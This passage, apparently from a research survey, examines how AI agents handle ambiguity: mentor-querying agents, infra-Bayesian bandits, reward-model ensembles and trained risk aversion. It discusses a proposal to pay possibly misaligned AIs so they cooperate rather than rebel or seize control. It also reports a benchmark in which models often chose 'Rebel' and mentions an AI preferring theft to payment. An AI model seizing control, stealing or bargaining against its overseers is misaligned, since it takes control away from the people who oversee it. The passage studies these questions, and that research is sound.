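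Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, the agent's own plan eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results rest on a lemma that, in the long run, every model in the belief set makes the same predictions as the true world-model about what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour.

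The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high *β* is.

A designer can't tell from the results whether the agent will stop asking after a thousand steps or a trillion. The agent also requires far too much computation to run unless its list of models is very simple.

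### Caution about events that have never happened

The lemma covers only what the agent actually does. The models may still disagree about everything else, and Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relies on this disagreement.

An assistant may never have wiped the backup drive, for example. The world-model *μ<sub>E</sub>* is identical to the true model, *μ*, except that it predicts zero reward forever once the drive has been wiped. Until then the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights, just as no feedback could separate *R*<sub>1</sub> from *R*<sub>2</sub>. If *μ<sub>E</sub>* starts with a hundredth of the weight of *μ*, and *μ* now holds 90 per cent of the total weight, then *μ<sub>E</sub>* holds 0.9 per cent. An assistant with *β* above 0.991 keeps *μ<sub>E</sub>* in its belief set. Because *μ<sub>E</sub>* assigns a value of zero to any plan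 that starts by wiping the drive, the assistant chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

The theorem says that the agent never causes the event *E* for the first time with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where *w(μ)* is the prior weight of the true model and *c<sub>E</sub>* is the ratio between the two weights. If *c<sub>E</sub>* is 0.01 and *w(μ)* is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a *β* of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at first, which would raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

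The designers do not have to describe the event or know that it is bad. But the agent cannot tell harmful novelties from useful ones, so it is just as wary of the first helpful reorganisation of the folder. It is warier of events that a simple program could recognise, because models with an elaborate trigger would normally start with less weight. At any given *β*, the agent will fail to guard against some intricate novelties.

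A demonstration ends this kind of caution at once. If the mentor wipes the drive and rewards continue, the agent discards *μ<sub>E</sub>* because its prediction was false. Even a million labels on photograph deletions would not rule out *μ<sub>E</sub>*.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses similar mathematics to bound the probability that a proposed action does harm. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds at all times:

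$$P(\text{harm})\;\le\;\max_i\frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\,P_i(\text{harm})}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

Here *i* indexes the rival theories, and *P(i\*)* is the prior weight of the true one. Suppose the most worrying theory has a posterior weight of 0.001 and gives the action a 50 per cent chance of harm. If *δ* is 0.1 and the true theory has a prior weight of 0.05, the bound is 10 per cent. If the true theory had a prior weight of only 0.0005, the bound would be above 1 and therefore useless. The bound falls as worrying theories lose weight, but a theory that differs from the true one only about untried actions keeps its weight relative to the true one.

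### Successors without a belief set

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get much the same behaviour from an agent that has a single prior and maximises expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it believes it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

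Suppose the agent expects 0.9 from carrying on as usual, and *L* is 1,000. A new scheme that otherwise yields the maximum of 1 is worth trying only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 10,000. The agent averages over its models like any other Bayesian, so it isn't averse to ambiguity. It is cautious because its prior allows such a large loss, just as the ordinary Bayesian assistant was cautious because of the −4.

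The agent hands control to a mentor in two situations. It does so for one step whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. It also does so at random, with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> at step *t*, for periods that slowly lengthen. The rate of random handovers falls slowly to zero. If the agent discounts each step's reward by 10 per cent relative to the step before, the formulas imply that the mentor still chooses about 19 per cent of the actions after a million steps and about 3 per cent after a billion.

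In return, the theorems are stronger than those from 2020. The agent does nearly as well as its best mentor, excluding mentors it consults very rarely, at all but roughly *T*<sup>2/3</sup> of the first *T* steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that no event that a short program can recognise will happen under the agent's own plan unless a mentor has already brought it about. Unlike the 2020 safety bound, theirs does not weaken in complex environments.

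The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts with no prior knowledge and asks its mentor for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen before. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof depends on the assumption that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably the less similar they are.

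This is close to the caution that suited the assistant with photographs and spreadsheets, provided that the similarity measure takes file type into account. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of relevant features *n* grows. The bound on the total shortfall over *T* steps grows as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on the average shortfall falls to 3 per cent of its starting level with one feature, but only to 53 per cent with ten.

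### A game against nature

Mentors help an agent to learn facts it could in principle know. Some things may be impossible to learn because they follow no stable pattern. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, models this as a repeated game. (In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks an "arm" and collects a reward.) A hypothesis assigns each arm a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One hypothesis is true, and the agent doesn't know which. In every round:

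1. the agent picks an arm;
2. nature picks any distribution from the true set for that arm;
3. the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects its reward.

The agent can learn about the sets, but not how nature chooses within them. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a town where a roughly constant number of residents go out each day. Some drive to the beach and the rest to the cinema, in proportions that nobody can predict. The algorithm can learn the total, but it has to prepare for the worst split every day. The game is only a way to represent aversion to uncertainty that the agent can't quantify, so nature need not be a real opponent.

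Epstein and Schneider's agent divided the world in a similar way, into fixed features and administrators it could never predict. Kosoy adds a standard of success. If *V*\* is the reward that the best arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than *T*, so its average reward approaches what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets in advance.

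This standard is less pessimistic than it looks. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret will do at least about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the assistant's hypotheses have the form "in every round, the probability that the user wants the deletion is at least *q*". If the probability never falls below 0.95, then *q* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.95 are both true. The first guarantees 0.25 per deletion and the second 0.75. A low-regret learner still plans for the worst case, but that case improves as it learns, so it ends up averaging about 0.75.

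The agent has to explore to learn this much. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents a simple learner that begins with a small set of possible average outcomes for each arm and enlarges that set only when a block of results falls outside it. A small set makes the worst case look mild, so the learner tries arms that a cautious agent would avoid. Its belief set widens with data instead of narrowing as usual, and the learner becomes more pessimistic as it sees what nature can do.

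The agent is therefore optimistic about the hypothesis and pessimistic about nature, and this combination gets it out of the certainty trap without a mentor. The approach suits traffic lights, where a bad day does no lasting damage. In other settings, Plaut and colleagues' objection to most learning theory applies, because an agent that tries everything may make a mistake it can't undo.

Kosoy and Pathak's main result is an efficient algorithm for one family of these problems, with regret that grows roughly as √*T*. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

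### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which extends these ideas to agents that update over long histories. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working prototype (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

Each member of the prototype's belief set has a probability distribution *μ*, a scale *λ* and an offset *b*, and gives a plan with return *f* the value

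$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

The agent uses the lowest of these values. When it observes something, it adds to *b* what its plan would have earned in the possibilities that the observation ruled out, rather than forgetting them.

This deals with the colleague's marks, which made an ordinary worst-case assistant give up value to avoid information. Suppose the colleague approves either 20 or 80 per cent of proposals, and the assistant plans to delete the files whatever the marks show. It then learns that the marks match.

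| Colleague approves | Delete after a match | Hold back after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Lowest | 0.50 | −0.14 |

These values include the deletions the assistant would have made if the marks had differed, so it still deletes the files and has no reason to avoid the report. Unlike an assistant with a rectangular belief set, it does not have to start out more pessimistic.

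Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian agent when its belief set has one member. In four two-armed bandits, the two agents' results were identical.

In their *adversarial bandit*, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, by a mechanism the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2 because its minimum probability is higher. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 keeps giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an opponent could be using those rewards to lure the agent into switching.

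If arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent loses 0.3 per round forever by pulling arm 2. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could lose as much as 0.5 per round, so the infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is better. But that comparison depends on the Bayesian agents being certain of one corner of the permitted range. As Aryal and colleagues say, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pull arm 2.

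The agent doesn't learn because its only hypothesis is the full range, which no run of rewards can narrow. If it also had the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays at least 0.65, and it met Appel and Kosoy's standard, it would have to exploit arm 1 whenever that hypothesis was true.

The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in the *trap bandit*. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but none for whether the world is risky. In the table, regret is the expected loss over a whole run, compared with knowing the true world:

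| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Judging from the figures, runs lasted 100 rounds and the trapped arm gave a penalty of 1,000 about once in every hundred pulls. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, after which the agent has learned to avoid it. In the mostly safe setting, a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

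The agent learns which arm gives more reward, but not whether the better arm is dangerous. The worse arm gives the same reward in safe and risky worlds, so once the agent pulls only that arm, it is in another certainty trap and can't get evidence about the danger. A mentor who pulled the better arm a few hundred times could supply the missing data.

Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how common traps are. Avoiding the arm that gives more reward in a safe world loses 0.4 per pull there but gains 9.6 per pull in a risky world. For a single pull, avoiding it is therefore better on average when the chance of a risky world is above 4 per cent. Aryal and colleagues tested only 1 and 99 per cent, which are far on either side of that threshold. The infra-Bayesian agent is most useful to a designer who can't say whether the chance is above or below 4 per cent.

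### Reward models with error bars

The agents described so far are mostly theoretical. In practice, developers often train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like an AI's behaviour, and then train the AI to score well on it. A common way to estimate the model's uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of reward models on the same human comparisons, each starting from different random settings, and measure how much they disagree. The ensemble serves as a small belief set. Ebtekar and Cohen mention work by Coste and colleagues that applies the worst-case rule directly to such a set.

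*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty from the number of comparisons instead. Its method, UA-PbRL, uses each recorded trajectory's wins and losses to form a Beta distribution for its chance of beating an average one. The standard deviation is 0.12 for 8 wins and 2 losses, but 0.04 for 80 wins and 20 losses. The method uses these distributions to train a reward model that outputs a range of rewards, and then a policy that maximises *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result in the worst cases.

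Xu and colleagues tested this on mazes and simulated robots, adding a region where random noise disturbed the agent's movements. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that each method's agent spent in that region. The ensembles had five members.

| Task | One reward model | Ensemble, maximises average | Ensemble, risk-averse | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 273 | 266 | 172 | 86 |
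| Maze 2 | 121 | 126 | 98 | 5 |
| Maze 3 | 71 | 107 | 54 | 28 |
| Ant robot | 58 | – | 51 | 22 |
| Swimmer robot | 333 | – | 220 | 114 |

An ensemble made little difference when the policy maximised the average, and in two of the mazes it made results slightly worse. The ensemble's disagreement has an effect only if the decision rule uses it. UA-PbRL also needs both its Beta distributions and its risk-averse objective. On the ant robot, replacing the Beta distributions with a uniform prior raised the time in the risky region from 22 steps to 44, and dropping the risk-averse objective raised it to 53.

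The results come from four random seeds and vary widely; in the first maze, the standard deviation is as large as the average. On the swimmer, UA-PbRL had the lowest average reward of all seven methods, although its worst episodes were better than those of the other methods. Xu and colleagues also report fewer harmful answers from two small language models, as judged by GPT-4o.

The way Xu and colleagues built the datasets gave the risky regions fewer comparisons per trajectory. Noise made the trajectories there more varied, so people would compare each one less often. Avoiding trajectories with few comparisons therefore also meant avoiding danger. Outside the experiment, a dangerous shortcut can be popular and get thousands of comparisons, so the same strategy would not rule it out.

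CVaR is sensitive to both chance and ignorance, but more data reduces only the ignorance. Suppose the assistant judges a batch of 100 deletions by the average result in the worst tenth of cases. If it knows that the user wants each deletion with probability 0.9, that average is about +24, because good and bad luck partly cancel within a batch. If it instead thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants only 70 per cent of them and an 80 per cent chance that she wants 95 per cent, the overall probability is still 0.9, but the average falls to about −68, because a wrong guess about her affects the whole batch. Enough labels would remove the caution that comes from not knowing what she wants.

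If the assistant applies the same rule to one deletion at a time, the first source is enough to stop it from deleting. When *p* is 0.9, the worst tenth of cases are all unwanted deletions, each worth −4. The assistant will delete only when *p* is above 0.98, so more labels confirming that *p* is 0.9 will not change its decision.

### When all the reward models agree

Disagreement within an ensemble should also shrink as comparisons accumulate, at least where the comparisons are informative. This is good if the members are converging on what people want, but they may be converging on a shared mistake.

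The lenient overseers, who approved 60 per cent of unwanted deletions, show how this could happen. Suppose five simple models each estimate *p* from their own random resample of the labels and treat every approval as genuine. Their estimates typically vary around 0.9 by about 0.03 with 100 labels and 0.003 with 10,000. The true value is 0.75, so a designer who uses disagreement among the models to measure uncertainty will become most confident when the assistant is losing 0.25 per deletion. Adding models would not help, because each one would have the same false assumption about the overseers.

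Large neural networks might disagree for longer about features that the comparisons don't settle, such as how bad a damaging deletion is when the evaluator sees only a log. But that disagreement would come from the networks' random starting points, and nothing ensures that any network's estimate is close to the truth. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has properly explained how ensemble disagreement relates to uncertainty in human preferences. Their main experiments use a fixed dataset for each task, so they don't show how disagreement changes as labels accumulate.

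A designer can avoid this false agreement by giving each member a different assumption about how lenient the overseers are. The resulting caution is built into the models, so no number of labels will remove it, but it again depends on the range of assumptions the designer picks. Similarly, if arm 2 in the adversarial bandit could actually give a reward as low as 0.1, the infra-Bayesian agent would still assume a guaranteed minimum of 0.4 and keep pulling that arm after a thousand rounds of evidence to the contrary.

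## Whether training changes the attitude to ambiguity itself

Most of the agents in the last section had their caution written into their rules or models, so feedback could change only their beliefs. In a neural network, by contrast, each correction adjusts the network's parameters, and nothing separates beliefs about the user from the policy for handling conflicting beliefs. After training, an assistant with estimates from 0.7 to 0.95 might be just as unsure of its user but delete the files anyway because it now acts on the middle of the range.

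### Why average reward favours neutrality

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on many simulated users, half of whom want 70 per cent of the proposed deletions and half of whom want 95 per cent. With each user, the assistant decides on one deletion, sees and remembers the label, then decides on another. The developer adjusts the parameters to raise the assistant's average score.

On the first decision, deleting earns −0.5 with the more demanding users and 0.75 with the others. The average is 0.125, so training favours deleting over holding back. On the second decision, six in seven of the users who rejected the first deletion are the more demanding kind, so deleting again after a rejection loses 0.32 on average. Deleting again after an approval gains 0.22. Training therefore produces an assistant that deletes at first, continues after an approval and stops after a rejection. A Bayesian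 whose prior matched the mix of users in training would make the same choices, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the assistant.

Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind explain why this happens in general. In *meta-learning*, a system with a memory trains on many related tasks without being told which one it faces. The policy with the highest average reward behaves as if it kept a probability for each task and updated it by Bayes' rule. The system may or may not compute those probabilities internally.

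An assistant that started with a worst-case rule would decline the first deletion and score 0 rather than 0.125. Training would push it towards deleting, even though it would be just as unsure which kind of user it had. If the developer instead scored the assistant by its results with the less favourable kind of user, deleting first would score −0.5 and training would preserve its caution.

The argument describes the best policy, which training may not reach. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an agent with no adjustment for risk, it was close to risk-neutral but not completely. The argument also covers only the situations that occur in training. Average reward doesn't determine how a system handles a request unlike any it has seen, which is where ambiguity aversion would be most useful.

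### An attitude learned from past disagreement

In the same 2022 study, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train ambiguity aversion instead of writing it into a rule. They first trained 20 neural networks separately to choose between two urns of ten marbles. White marbles were worth 0, green ones +1 and red ones −1. After training, the networks' estimates agreed for these colours but differed when an urn contained a colour that had not appeared in training.

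Another network, the *top policy*, then learned to make the final choice. For each urn, it saw only the average of the 20 networks' value estimates and a measure of how much they disagreed. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the 20 networks. A blue marble was worth −1, 0, +1 or +2, depending on the version of the experiment.

Finally, the researchers added yellow marbles, which no part of the system had seen, and offered an urn of white marbles as the alternative. As the number of yellow marbles rose, the outputs of the 20 networks differed more. The system also became more likely to choose the white urn if blue marbles had been worth −1, and more likely to choose the urn with yellow marbles if blue marbles had been worth a positive amount.

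The attitude also carried over to agents that had to discover the contents of the urns over 20 draws, and to a small grid world where an agent collected marbles. In the grid world, an agent whose earlier novelties had been harmful picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey marbles. It also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because avoiding grey marbles hindered it.

The top policy was still maximising average reward. It avoided disagreement because disagreement had usually come before a loss, so its attitude was a kind of prediction that new feedback can change. Suppose an assistant of this design gets labels whatever it does, and its networks disagree about 100 proposed deletions. If the user wants only 60 of them, deletion is worth −1 on average, and the top policy learns to hold back when the networks disagree. If she then wants 285 of the next 300, the average over all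 400 rises to 0.31, and the top policy learns to go ahead. It will then also go ahead with unfamiliar requests of a completely different kind, even though it has learned nothing about them.

The caution can also fade without any change in attitude. If the 20 networks kept training with yellow marbles, their estimates would converge, and the top policy would treat yellow as familiar. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as learning that reduces ambiguity to risk. The experiments don't test this directly, because the researchers stopped training the 20 networks before they trained the top policy.

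*Risk* aversion has been trained by making outcomes that the agent valued less come up more often than their true probabilities warranted. This distortion has the same form as the opponent's choice in multiplier preferences. With a penalty of 5, an assistant whose user wanted 90 per cent of deletions would see only 77 per cent succeed in training, and would learn to hold back. Ordinary feedback would then tend to undo this caution, because deleting earns 0.5 on average at the true probabilities.

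For most of the later agents in the previous section, the designers choose the pessimistic rule themselves instead of training the agent to adopt it. For example, a developer may take the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. More recent attempts to train an attitude, described below, use language models and concern risk rather than ambiguity.

### What learning does to people's attitudes

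Economists have asked a similar question about people. Someone who becomes more willing to bet on an urn after seeing some draws from it may have learned about its contents, become less averse to ambiguity, or both. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure beliefs separately from choices.

In *Learning under ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025) used bets on an urn with an unknown proportion of winning chips, and varied how many draws people saw before choosing. After the draws, they asked what people believed and measured each person's *matching probability*, the known chance of winning that the person considered exactly as good as the bet. If someone believes the chance of winning is 60 per cent but considers a known 50 per cent chance just as good, the gap reflects ambiguity aversion.

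That gap could shrink with learning even if the person's attitude stayed the same, because more draws leave less ambiguity. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore also analysed the choices with the smooth ambiguity model, which separates a person's attitude to ambiguity from the amount of ambiguity they face. Both analyses showed attitudes moving towards neutrality. With small samples, this shift affected people's preferences about as much as their departures from Bayes' rule did.

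In the smooth model, the result means that *φ* becomes straighter with experience, whereas the earlier convergence results held it fixed. The smooth-model assistant needed 12 approvals before deleting files when its ambiguity-aversion parameter was 4, but only 5 when the parameter was 1. If the parameter fell from 4 to 1 as the approvals came in, the assistant would delete the files before the twelfth approval, and its developer might attribute this entirely to the evidence.

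*The effect of learning on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018) found a different pattern in choices about newly listed stocks, which had no price history. An early summary from the Toulouse School of Economics (2013) divides the attitude into two parts. *Pessimism* lowers the value of every ambiguous bet, while *likelihood insensitivity* means treating probabilities as closer to fifty-fifty than they are. As people received more information, their insensitivity fell substantially, but their pessimism hardly changed. According to the published paper, behaviour moved towards expected utility, though large departures remained even when people had the most information.

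The two parts would affect an assistant differently. Suppose insensitivity moves every probability 40 per cent of the way towards one half. The assistant then treats a 90 per cent chance that the user wants a deletion as 74 per cent, and holds back. It treats a 10 per cent chance as 26 per cent, so it would be too willing to act when success is unlikely. Learning that reduced its insensitivity would make it more willing to make deletions the user probably wants and more careful about those she probably doesn't.

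Bricet (2018), in *Precise versus imprecise datasets*, cites the stock experiment as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a stable trait. The experiment is limited evidence for this because Baillon and colleagues observed little pessimism or ambiguity aversion to begin with, so neither could have fallen much.

In Bricet's own experiment, people chose between bags that each contained 200 blue and red balls in unknown proportions. They saw 100 draws from one bag and 10 from the other, with nearly the same share of blue, such as 51 blue out of 100 and 5 out of 10. People bet on both colours, so a consistent preference for the bag with more draws would indicate ambiguity aversion. Among the answers that met a basic consistency condition, about two-thirds fitted expected utility. About two-thirds of the rest were ambiguity-averse and the others ambiguity-seeking. People who have data about both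 options therefore often look neutral, but the experiment can't establish that the data changed their attitudes, because it didn't test the same people before and after they saw data.

Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, found a change in how people used evidence. They recruited 113 students and dropped 7 who seemed not to understand the task. Each student faced one of two urns with four marbles, at least one black and at least one white. Only some knew the random process that had filled the urn. The experimenters drew four sets of three marbles. Between sets, the students chose between fixed sums of money and a bet that paid $33 for black and $5 for white.

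The students who knew the process learned much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Those who didn't gave new draws too much weight, even after the researchers allowed for their starting beliefs. If an assistant with a uniform prior counted every approval twice, it would start deleting after two approvals instead of four. An observer who saw only its choices might mistake this overreaction for a loss of ambiguity aversion. Because every bet in this experiment was on black, a student who put a low value on the bet might seem to dislike ambiguity but only expect fewer black marbles.

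These studies disagree partly because they count different things as a change in attitude. Abdellaoui and colleagues measured beliefs and attributed part of the remaining change to attitude, Baillon and colleagues split attitude into two components, and Moreno and Rosokha let the weight on new evidence vary. The settings also differ, and attitudes towards marbles may not match attitudes towards stocks. Zimper and Ma built their stubborn updating rule to explain other experiments, in which violations of Savage's axioms survived statistical learning. The human evidence therefore doesn't support assuming either that the attitude is fixed or that experience reliably removes it.

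### Ambiguity aversion in language models

Some language models are strongly ambiguity-averse. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason before answering by having them choose between a known 50 per cent chance of winning and an unknown mix, with the payoffs matched. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion, which they count among the main ways the models differ from people.

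Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, showed almost no risk aversion. When given the probabilities, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, weighted outcomes close to their stated probabilities, and valued money almost linearly. But it still strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. A developer who tested it only on gambles with stated probabilities would have mistaken it for an ordinary expected-value maximiser.

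This is consistent with the argument that average reward produces neutrality, because developers don't usually train language models on the payoffs from urns. They train them to predict text, much of it written by ambiguity-averse people, and then to give answers that raters or automatic checks reward. If raters prefer to see an assistant choose the known urn, a system that maximises its average rating will choose it every time, so its advice will be ambiguity-averse even though it is neutral about ambiguity in its own reward.

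Tak and colleagues also shifted the preference without giving the model any information about the odds. Prompting it to respond as if sad made it slightly more ambiguity-averse, but adding a "sadness" vector to its internal activations made it less so, especially at high stakes, which matches the direction found in studies of people. The model's rule for handling uncertainty therefore seems easier to change than a designer might hope.

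Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, suggest that preference training might make models' attitude to ambiguity more like people's. They gave twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a set of classic problems, including one of Ellsberg's. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, while Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On questions about probability, newer and larger models gave less human-like and more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

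Bini and colleagues conjecture that the trend on preference questions comes partly from a greater reliance on RLHF. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models also differed in size, data and design. The models are now several generations old, and the score for preferences combines ambiguity aversion with other biases. A prompt telling the models to think as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

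No published study seems to have measured the same language model's ambiguity aversion before and after preference training. Such a test could use a subject on which the training provides no evidence. For example, an assistant could be trained on labels about file deletions and tested on Ellsberg's urns. Suppose it always chose the urn with the known mix of colours before training, whichever colour it had to bet on, and was indifferent between the urns afterwards. Since the training provided no evidence about the balls, the assistant's attitude to ambiguity would have changed. However, the urns are famous, so its answers might reflect what it has read about them and be a poor guide to what it does with files.

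### Before and after training for risk

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared attitudes to risk in models at different stages of training. Standard utility functions fitted the choices of models trained to follow instructions, but none of the functions tested fitted the choices of models with only their initial training or models that had been through RLHF. So further preference training doesn't necessarily make a model behave more like a textbook utility maximiser. The study also found that training on multiple-choice questions about financial and operational risks could change a model's risk preferences.

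*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compares a base model with versions fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful or honest, or all three. Each version answered hypothetical investment questions 100 times, after an instruction to be either risk-loving or risk-averse. The table gives some of the average investments:

| Model | Told to be | Ordinary stakes | 10 times higher | 50 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
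| Base | risk-loving | 6.16 | 60.53 | 260.35 |
| Base | risk-averse | 5.52 | 47.98 | 197.55 |
| Harmless | risk-loving | 5.20 | 50.50 | 237.00 |
| Harmless | risk-averse | 0.37 | 1.18 | 223.31 |
| All three | risk-loving | 0.99 | 13.43 | 69.06 |
| All three | risk-averse | 0.65 | 10.20 | 27.00 |

At ordinary stakes, the model trained on all three goals invested only about a sixth as much as the base model when both were told to be risk-loving. Training had evidently changed more than its default answer, since an explicit instruction did not restore the base model's behaviour. The harmless model followed both instructions at ordinary stakes and at ten times that level, but at fifty times it invested nearly as much when told to be risk-averse as when told to be risk-loving. The answers varied a lot, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but the results suggest that caution at one level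 of stakes may not carry over to another.

### Training risk aversion on purpose

That problem is central to the safety proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to be risk-averse in *resources*, such as money and computing power. An AI with the wrong goals might then prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing control.

Their ideal is a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion,

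$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w},$$

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* measures its risk aversion. With *α* at 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility can never exceed 1, so even control of the universe is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that people would honour a promised payment with probability 51 per cent. It will cooperate for a payment *x* if

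$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5,$$

which takes a little under $400. Paid as a steady income, and with the AI discounting the future at 10 per cent a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

Thornley and MacAskill chose this function partly because its attitude to a given gamble would not change as the AI grew richer. They also think an AI with such preferences would be unlikely to want to change them. The proposal fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of being paid. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because the AI might prefer a small, safe theft to a larger payment it may not receive. With *α* at 0.1, it would steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

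Some researchers are cautiously optimistic that training could make an AI risk-averse, since it needs only a rough tendency in that direction and developers can easily tell which choices to reward. But developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its risk aversion extended to enormous ones.

RiskAverseOOD, a 2026 benchmark, tests this on small language models. The researchers trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked them to choose between a safe option, "Cooperate", and a risky one, "Rebel", with astronomical amounts of resources at stake. Qwen3-8B chose "Cooperate" about 2 per cent of the time before training and about 70 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Two other methods had smaller effects. Direct preference optimisation,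 which uses pairs of better and worse answers, raised the rate to 52 per cent, and adding a vector to the model's activations raised it to 39 per cent.

Other models gave similar results. The attitude extended partly to other goods, including computing time, lives saved and money for a user. The training did not significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge. A reward model trained on the same problem scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 per cent of comparisons, although recognising a cautious answer is easier than producing one. Even the best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time in hypothetical questions with no real stakes.

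These experiments show that a few simple methods can instil an attitude that extends well beyond the training examples, though not reliably. They don't show that the attitude would last through later training on other tasks. They also concern a different attitude from ambiguity aversion. An AI with Thornley and MacAskill's utility function can assign a single probability to each possibility, so it need not be averse to ambiguity. It would also have no special reason to leave the user's files alone, because a mistaken deletion harms the user without changing the AI's own resources.

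A comparable experiment on value uncertainty would train an assistant to hold back when its estimates of a user's wishes disagree, and then test it on unfamiliar requests. It would have to vary the disagreement separately from the average estimate, or the assistant might learn only to avoid deletions that are probably unwanted. The yellow marbles are the closest test so far, but the top policy there saw only the average estimate and the amount of disagreement, so it had to treat yellow marbles like blue ones. A language model sees the whole request, so it could learn to be cautious about photographs and spreadsheets but not about disagreement.

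## Deference to developers as feedback accumulates

An assistant can hold back without involving anyone else, but to defer to a human it also needs a reason to expect her to decide better. In the off-switch game, the reason is that the human knows what she wants and the robot does not. She gradually loses that advantage as the robot learns what she wants from feedback.

### The shrinking value of a veto

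When Rob's estimate of the hotel booking's worth to Alice ranged from −40 to 60, asking her first was worth 8 more than booking outright. Neth also considers a more confident Rob, whose estimate is spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.9, and an approved booking is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. The gain of 0.5 comes from her veto, which prevents a 10 per cent chance of a booking worth −5 to her on average.

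So small a gain depends on Alice answering almost perfectly. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie, even to herself. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, whether or not she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth

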